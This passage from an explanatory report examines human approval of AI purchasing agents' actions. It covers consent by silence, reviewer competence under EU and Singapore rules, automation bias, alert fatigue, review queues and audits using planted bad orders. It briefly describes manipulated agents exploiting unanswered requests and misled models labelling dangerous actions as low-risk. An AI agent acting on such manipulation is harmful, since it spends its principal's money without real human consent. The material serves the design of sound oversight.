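| $1,800 part for a stopped machine | $6,000 | $1,800 | 77% |
| $4,000 order to a new supplier | $100 | $4,000 | 2.4% |
| $7,200 of printers | $20 | $7,200 | 0.3% |

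If one order in a hundred is bad, the firm should refuse the printers and buy the part. Under the formula, it should also accept the new supplier, but this result is fragile. Once a dishonest supplier or a manipulated agent knows that silence means approval, it can send bad orders while Dana is away. The share of bad orders among unanswered requests could then rise well above 2.4%, even if it stays at 1% among the requests she answers.

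Ordering the part would still be justified if bad orders became much more common, but only if the machine has really stopped. An agent could describe any purchase as urgent, so the evidence has to come from a source the agent does not control, such as the machine's fault signal or a shift manager.

If Dana can foresee an emergency like this, she can authorise the purchase in the mandate, so her silence never has to count as consent. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has a middle tier for such cases, in which medium-risk actions go ahead and a person is notified. She could also authorise a smaller step, such as paying a refundable deposit to reserve the part until someone answers.

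Sometimes the agent asks to stop something. Suppose the purchasing agent discovers during Dana's flight that an earlier order went to a fraudulent company, and asks to cancel the payment before the bank sends it at five o'clock. If the component treats her silence as a refusal, the payment goes through. In a case like this, the mandate should let the agent pause the payment without asking and let Dana decide whether to cancel it after she lands.

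## What a human reviewer needs besides authority

Dana may be available, with the authority and time to decide on an order, and still not know enough to judge it. Suppose the supplier no longer makes the $1,800 machine part and offers a replacement, so the purchasing agent stops and asks her whether to buy it. Dana knows the budget and what a part like this usually costs. Only the maintenance engineer knows whether the replacement fits, but he isn't authorized to approve purchases. If Dana clicks "approve" without consulting him, the log will show a genuine approval by the principal, even though nobody has checked whether the replacement fits.

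The most serious objection to principal-only resolution is that it picks a resolver by authority, and someone with authority may lack the knowledge, information or time to decide well. A supervising agent with access to the parts catalogue might well judge the order better than Dana. That would not give it authority she had withheld, so the firm needs a way to get the relevant knowledge to the person who holds the authority.

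### Competence, training and authority in the AI Act

The EU AI Act treats authority as only one of a reviewer's qualifications. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable them to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

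Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A manager who may overrule the system but cannot interpret its output does not meet this standard, and neither does a trained analyst who has no authority to overrule it. The Act doesn't specify how much training is enough or how many cases one person may handle in an hour. The article does not mention time, though an organisation could reasonably count it as part of "support".

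Article 14(4)(b) requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency toward over-reliance. A supplier might try to meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual. Sato reads the article as requiring oversight systems to prevent over-reliance, and presents the fatigue rule in the Human Escalation Mechanism as an answer to that stronger requirement. A stop button is also weak evidence of oversight, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

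None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that EU safety law already covers. Dana's purchasing agent is probably in neither group, since buying equipment is not on the list.

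### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Whether a human really took part in a decision already matters under an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

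The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a company can't escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every result. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a harder case in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to a woman on the basis of her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

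The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the bank would have been answerable for a decision based on a score it couldn't explain, while the rules on automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA to explain it.

The judgment concerns decisions about individuals, so it does not govern whether Dana buys printers from a company, but its reasoning describes a risk in her firm. Suppose the supervising agent marks each order "recommended" or "not recommended" before it reaches Dana, and she always follows the mark. She holds the authority, but the supervising agent in effect makes the decision, even though the resolver check bars this intermediary from doing so.

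The Court did not say what percentage of agreement counts as drawing strongly on a score. Agreement alone would be a poor test for Dana, because she should follow good recommendations, and it matters more whether she would notice a bad one.

### Singapore's guidelines and its framework for agents

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has also addressed the human weaknesses of reviewers. Its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes that this includes agents. MAS's expectations are proportionate to the risk.

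The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) lists human oversight, testing and monitoring among the expected controls. Institutions should meet the expectations on governance and risk assessment from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) places human control over AI systems in the later phase. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance about agents would help.

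MAS's November 2025 consultation draft was more specific about reviewers. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and institutions should document interventions. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* adds that staff need real authority and technical understanding. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias but not fatigue, which matters more as a reviewer's queue grows.

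A separate MAS paper of 3 July 2026 proposes Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework the regulator developed with banks and technology companies. SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), software at the checkpoint first confirms the agent's identity, then compares the proposed action with the institution's controls, which can include mandates from users. A "disposition engine" then chooses one of four outcomes, and a tamper-evident log records the choice.

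The outcomes are to deny the action, execute it automatically, escalate it, or "observe" it. According to Fintech News Singapore, an observed action goes ahead while the system flags it for monitoring. This lets a bank avoid interrupting a reviewer over every slightly unusual payment, but anyone who checks a flagged payment afterwards can no longer stop it. If Dana's firm used such an engine, it could observe an unusually large order from a known supplier but would have to escalate an order from a new supplier, because Dana has reserved that decision.

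SAFR creates no duties. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it does not anticipate future guidance or expectations. A bank therefore cannot assume that a SAFR checkpoint will convince its supervisor that the checkpoint's reviewers are competent.

### How often people approve

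In its account of building auto mode for Claude Code, Anthropic reports that users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the requests, although writers often cite it as proof that people approve without reading.

Suppose 1,000 requests include ten dangerous ones, and the reviewers refuse 70, for an approval rate of 93%. They may have refused all ten dangerous requests and 60 harmless ones they didn't want. Refusing 70 at random would give the same approval rate but stop fewer than one dangerous request on average.

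A test of human review needs requests whose correct answers the researchers already know. The study in which Anthropic's paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands met this condition. But its result is probably closer to a lower limit on how well people review requests than to an estimate of how well a buyer would review them with her firm's money at stake.

Regular users also change how they supervise. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of attention than approving each step. But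 an interruption comes after the agent has started. People who distrust the tool may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

For Dana, a pattern like this would be acceptable with orders she can cancel, but of little use for a payment that leaves the bank within seconds.

### Automation bias

Research on automation bias long predates AI agents. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, many of them about software that advises doctors. In pooled results from comparable experiments, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

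Knowing the subject helps a reviewer, but it isn't enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
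|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have concluded that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still followed the machine's suggestion more than half the time. The very experienced group had only five radiologists, so its percentages are rough.

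Telling reviewers to be careful probably won't solve this. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, and Dana would usually be doing something else when a request arrives.

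Dangerous requests are also hard to notice because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. These percentages don't apply to reading purchase orders, which isn't a visual search, but the cause may well apply, because someone who has seen 99 acceptable orders expects the next one to be acceptable too.

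### Thirty-six seconds for each request

An agent can ask questions much faster than a person can answer them. If agents send one reviewer 100 requests an hour, the time for each is

3,600 seconds / 100 = 36 seconds.

At 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 140 words in that time. This leaves no time to look up the supplier, compare a price or ask the engineer about a part, even if the reviewer takes no breaks and does no other work.

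Dana needs two minutes per order, so she can review 30 an hour. If 100 arrive each hour, 70 remain unanswered after the first hour and 560 after an eight-hour day. Clearing that backlog would take her another 18 hours and 40 minutes. The firm would need at least four people working at her pace to keep up, but under principal-only resolution it can't simply add them, because only she has the right to approve orders.

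Even a queue she can keep up with may be slow. Suppose requests arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour, and a reviewer can complete μ an hour, with some taking longer than others. In a standard model of queues, the average wait before review starts is

W = λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

If Dana can review 30 requests an hour (μ = 30), the wait is about two minutes when 16 requests arrive each hour, ten minutes when 25 do, and 58 minutes when 29 do. A firm that schedules Dana to review for nearly every minute of the day should expect long delays and strong pressure on her to speed up.

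People who receive many alerts are less likely to respond to each one. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians whose software reminded them of recommended tests and treatments. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each further reminder during the same visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance, but the study found no evidence that a heavier workload alone did. This suggests that repetitive requests may do more harm at Dana's firm than a busy day. However, the study was observational, and its clinicians ignored reminders, whereas a tired approver is more likely to click "yes" so that the work can continue.

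Review also costs money. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, writes in The Business Times (*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*) that, according to McKinsey, human oversight accounts for 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Pan does not name a study or describe how McKinsey measured the cost, so the figure is weak evidence for other kinds of work. He uses it to argue that each checkpoint should have a stated purpose and that banks should find out whether it catches serious problems or only adds delay, though neither recommendation depends on the percentage.

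### Asking fewer questions

The most direct remedy is to stop asking reviewers about actions that need no decision. In 2025, Anthropic tested one way to do this by having its staff run Claude Code in a sandbox, and *Beyond permission prompts* reports that permission requests fell by 84%. The same reduction would cut 100 requests an hour to 16 and give the reviewer 3 minutes and 45 seconds for each. Anthropic did not measure whether users judged the remaining requests better.

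Reviewers may miss fewer dangerous requests when they see fewer harmless ones. If one of the original 100 requests was dangerous and the 84 that disappeared were all harmless, the reviewer would now face one dangerous request in 16. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed fewer of the items they were searching for when those items were more common.

Reducing the number of approval requests helps only if the right ones are removed. AWS recommends sorting actions by risk. As a baseline, an agent may read data without asking, needs one reviewer for minor changes, and needs stricter approval for payments, deletions or messages to outsiders. The sorting should also take into account circumstances such as an unusual hour or a sudden burst of requests. Fixed rules should determine the final risk rating, because text that has misled the agent could also persuade a language model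 to label a dangerous action as low-risk.

AWS also accepts standing approvals for routine work, but advises against any that cover every future operation of a type. Approving "orders of this toner from this supplier, up to $200" would spare Dana routine reviews, while approving "office supplies" would leave a whole class of purchases unreviewed. This advice is sensible, but it comes from a vendor and has no trial results behind it. Automated reviewers can shorten the queue further, under the same conditions as any other delegation of the resolver role.

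Raising limits must not remove reserved decisions. Orders from new suppliers may be a small part of Dana's queue, but they are where she most needs the time the firm saves elsewhere.

### An expert advises and the principal decides

When the reviewer lacks knowledge, more time won't help. Dana could study the replacement part for an hour and still not know whether it fits. The control component can send the question of fit to the maintenance engineer and keep the question of purchase for her:

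1. The component holds the order and identifies what is in doubt, here whether part B can replace part A.
2. It sends that question to the engineer, whom the firm has named in advance for technical questions.
3. The engineer records a finding and its basis, such as "fits; same shaft and voltage, checked against the machine's manual".
4. Dana sees the order and the finding, and approves or refuses.

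The engineer supplies only a fact, so he needs no authority to buy the part. The agent should not choose the expert, for the same reason that it should not choose a deputy. If the engineer doesn't answer, the component should notify Dana that nobody has checked the part, because a missing warning is easy to mistake for a favourable finding.

Suppose 5% of replacement parts don't fit, Dana can't tell which, and the engineer detects 90% of them. If a wrong part costs the firm its full price, his advice saves

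0.05 × 0.9 × $1,800 = $81

per order on average. Ten minutes of his time at $60 an hour costs $10, so asking him pays if the wait costs the firm less than $71. A machine that stands idle could easily cost more than that in an hour, so the engineer would have to answer quickly. For an urgent part, the component should put the question to him as soon as the agent stops and not after Dana has opened the request.

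Dana may also use the engineer's advice badly. *Advice Taking and Decision-Making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews experiments in which people made a judgement, received advice and could then revise their answer. People typically gave their own opinion too much weight, though they discounted experts' advice less than other people's. Most of the experiments used estimates with a known right answer, and they did not test the approval of agents' actions. Dana might instead approve whatever the engineer clears, including a part that fits but costs three times the usual price. The screen should therefore present the engineer's finding as an answer to the technical question, not as a general recommendation to buy.

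If nearly all the doubt about spare parts is technical, the firm may do better to give the engineer a small budget and let him approve the parts himself. He would then have both the knowledge to decide and the authority, which Dana would have given him deliberately.

### What the request screen should show

Reviewers can also fail because the request contains too little information. AWS considers it a mistake to show only the proposed action and recommends including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. Dana needs the sources and consequences. It is less clear that Dana needs the agent's reasoning, since a bad order can come with a persuasive explanation.

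In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested how explanations affected people who classified reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A screen could therefore keep the agent's reasoning one click away and show facts Dana can check, such as the last price the firm paid and the date the supplier registered as a company.

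Sato's draft regulates the form of a request in more detail. When a reviewer has several options, the component must show between two and five, describe the consequence of each in plain language and say whether the firm could undo it. It may not use loaded words, such as adding "unfortunately" to "This action will delete the booking record". The options appear in random or alphabetical order so that nobody can place a favourite first.

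The component may still mark one option as its recommendation. The mammography experiment suggests that this mark could influence the decision more than the sequence or wording of the options. When the firm wants Dana's own judgement on an order, it should leave out the recommendation or show it only after she has answered.

Experimental evidence supports delaying an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient substitutions that would make meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so approvers will probably turn such a feature off if they can.

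Changing the appearance of a request can also help people keep noticing it. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment in which some users saw the same security warning each time and others saw versions that varied in appearance. Both groups heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller with varied warnings. Dana's firm could reserve a distinctive screen for orders from new suppliers, because she would soon get used to alarming screens if every request had one.

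### Limits on the pace of approval

A firm can also stop someone from approving too quickly. Sato's fatigue rule does this with a "Human Readiness Score" between 0 and 1, which the component calculates before it accepts an approval. The score is a weighted average of five measures. If it falls below 0.40 and there is a further sign of haste, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, the component refuses approvals from that person for 30 minutes by default. The firm may set this period to between ten minutes and 24 hours.

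Sato illustrates the rule with an invented procurement case. An agent sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes, and after the fortieth approval the reviewer's response time has fallen from 45 seconds to under three. The table applies the default weights to that reviewer and to a colleague who has spent only five seconds on each request from the start. Both have approved every request without giving a reason, are early in their permitted session and show no signs of strain.

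| Measure | Weight | Reviewer who speeds up | Reviewer who is always quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time compared with the person's own baseline | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Variety of decisions | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Written reasons, where the draft recommends them | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of session | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Signs of emotional strain | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.35** | **0.60** |

The rule detects a change in behaviour better than a lack of time. It stops a reviewer who speeds up, but not one who has never read a request properly, because five seconds is that person's normal pace. Their score of 0.60 doesn't even trigger the warning, which the component logs below 0.55. The rule would have the same weakness with a reviewer who has only 36 seconds per request all day.

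Reviewers can also satisfy it without reading more carefully. If the first reviewer pasted a stock reason into a quarter of the requests, the score would rise to 0.40 and approvals could continue. Sato forbids showing people their scores, which makes this harder to learn, but a reviewer would soon notice what seems to prevent interruptions.

Under principal-only resolution, requests accumulate during the rest period. At the rate in Sato's example, about 16 more would arrive in 30 minutes, and the component has to present the waiting requests again afterwards. A deputy with authority over those orders could take some of them, and the firm could let the others wait if their deadlines allow it. Requests can still be refused during the rest period, because the rule blocks only approvals.

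Nobody appears to have published a trial of this rule, and Sato leaves how to adjust its thresholds between countries to a later document. A simpler limit follows from the load calculation. If a proper review takes two minutes, the component could cap the requests it releases to Dana at 30 an hour and report the excess to whoever sets the agents' limits. That would also work if she has been too fast from the beginning, although it would not make her read during the two minutes.

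### Testing whether review works

The firm has to give Dana some bad orders to find out whether she notices them. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images they examine. Dana's firm could plant orders with a wrong price or an unregistered supplier, tell her in general terms that it does so, and block them in the ordering system even if she approves them. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, recommends regular audits of human oversight in its guidance on AI agents, and such an audit could measure how many of the planted orders Dana catches.

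A few tests give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's miss rate. If Dana misses four of 20 planted orders, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 6% and 44%. Even if she catches all 20, she might still miss more than one in ten over the long run.

Planted cases may improve performance as well as measure it. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback, and these people then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. Dana could review ten practice orders at the start of the week, several of them bad, and learn at once which bad ones she had missed.

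The firm also has to accept Dana's refusals. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that reviewers must be able to object without penalty, because otherwise nobody will. If Dana's bonus depends on how quickly her department completes purchases, each careful refusal costs her money. A firm that tracks her delays should also give her credit for the bad orders she stops.
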